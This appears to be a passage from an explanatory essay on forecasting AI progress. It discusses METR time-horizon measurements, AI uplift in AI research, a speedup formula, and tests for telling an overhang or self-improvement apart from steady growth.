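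Some forecasts predicted faster progress than has occurred. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. Todd cites a range of 70% to 90%.

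Many people expected better training environments to cause a jump in AI progress. Greenblatt replied later in 2025 that the trend already included such improvements, since each year's growth had always depended on several advances that seemed remarkable to the people making them. Progress since then has stayed close to the fast trend, which supports this view. But Greenblatt also noted that a simple extrapolation put month-long tasks about three years away. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from one working week in autumn 2026, agents would reach a working month in spring 2027, more than a year earlier than that extrapolation implied.

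### AI that helps train agents

The trend could steepen if agents do more of the work of training their successors. They already write tasks, build environments, judge attempts and repair training code. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested part of this directly. It randomly assigned people to spend eight hours speeding up a fine-tuning script with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, making it 1.8 times as fast. The study was a pilot with only one task, which had a clear measure of success.

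Faster coding need not make the whole of development much faster. If a share a of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the overall speed-up is

1 / (1 − a + a/s)

If coding takes half of development time and becomes five times as fast, development becomes 1.7 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, development would only double in speed, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for training runs.

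METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also estimates the effect on a whole company, based on eleven weeks in which METR staff had access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models had probably improved about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

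The main measurement, an index that combines many benchmarks, gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR arrived at 80%. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the assessment, concludes that there is no clear bottleneck and that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, could begin in 2027. This forecast extrapolates from about a year of data with wide uncertainty.

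Greenblatt doubted in 2025 that models would suddenly become able to build good environments for themselves. Models will help people build environments before they can build them alone, so the effect on AI progress should grow gradually. In the podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, Patel described a long-held expectation that the need for compute and for data from human experts would hold back self-improvement.

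Weak judgment could also limit how much agents speed up AI research. Some research tasks, such as speeding up a script, have clear measures of success, but choosing a research direction does not. If agents improve mainly at tasks with clear measures, people will still have to do the rest, which limits the overall speedup according to the formula above.

### Telling a jump from steady growth

One model's result isn't enough to show which kind of progress is under way. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, compared with 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5 less than three months earlier. If horizons had doubled every 129 days, METR's later estimate for the period since 2023, Opus 4.6 would have reached about 7 or 8 hours. But its 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 61 hours, so it may have been on trend.

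The shape of the curve over several models is more informative, along with what happens when developers apply new training to old base models:

| What is happening | Time horizon on a logarithmic scale | Old base models with the new agent training |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth from many advances | Stays near a straight line | Improve somewhat |
| Release of an overhang | Jumps, then continues at about the old slope | Improve a great deal at little cost |
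| A breakthrough in pretraining | Jumps, and may then return to the old slope | Improve little |
| AI speeding up its own development | Becomes steeper with each generation | May improve, depending on what the AI has made better |

The experiment in the last column is the most direct test for an overhang. A developer would train a base model from two years ago with the current tasks, rewards and scaffold, then record the gain and the compute used. A large gain for under 1% of the pretraining compute would mean that the ability had been available all along for little extra compute. If the same gain required as much compute as pretraining, it would have come from the added compute.

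To identify self-improvement, researchers would also need to know how much compute and staff had grown, since a company that doubles both can speed up without help from AI. They would need to compare several developers and include tasks outside the training domains. Outsiders may see a jump late because companies use new models internally before releasing them. Metavert reports that in early 2026 METR estimated time horizons of about 12 hours for the best public models and judged that companies' internal models had probably reached 16 hours or more.
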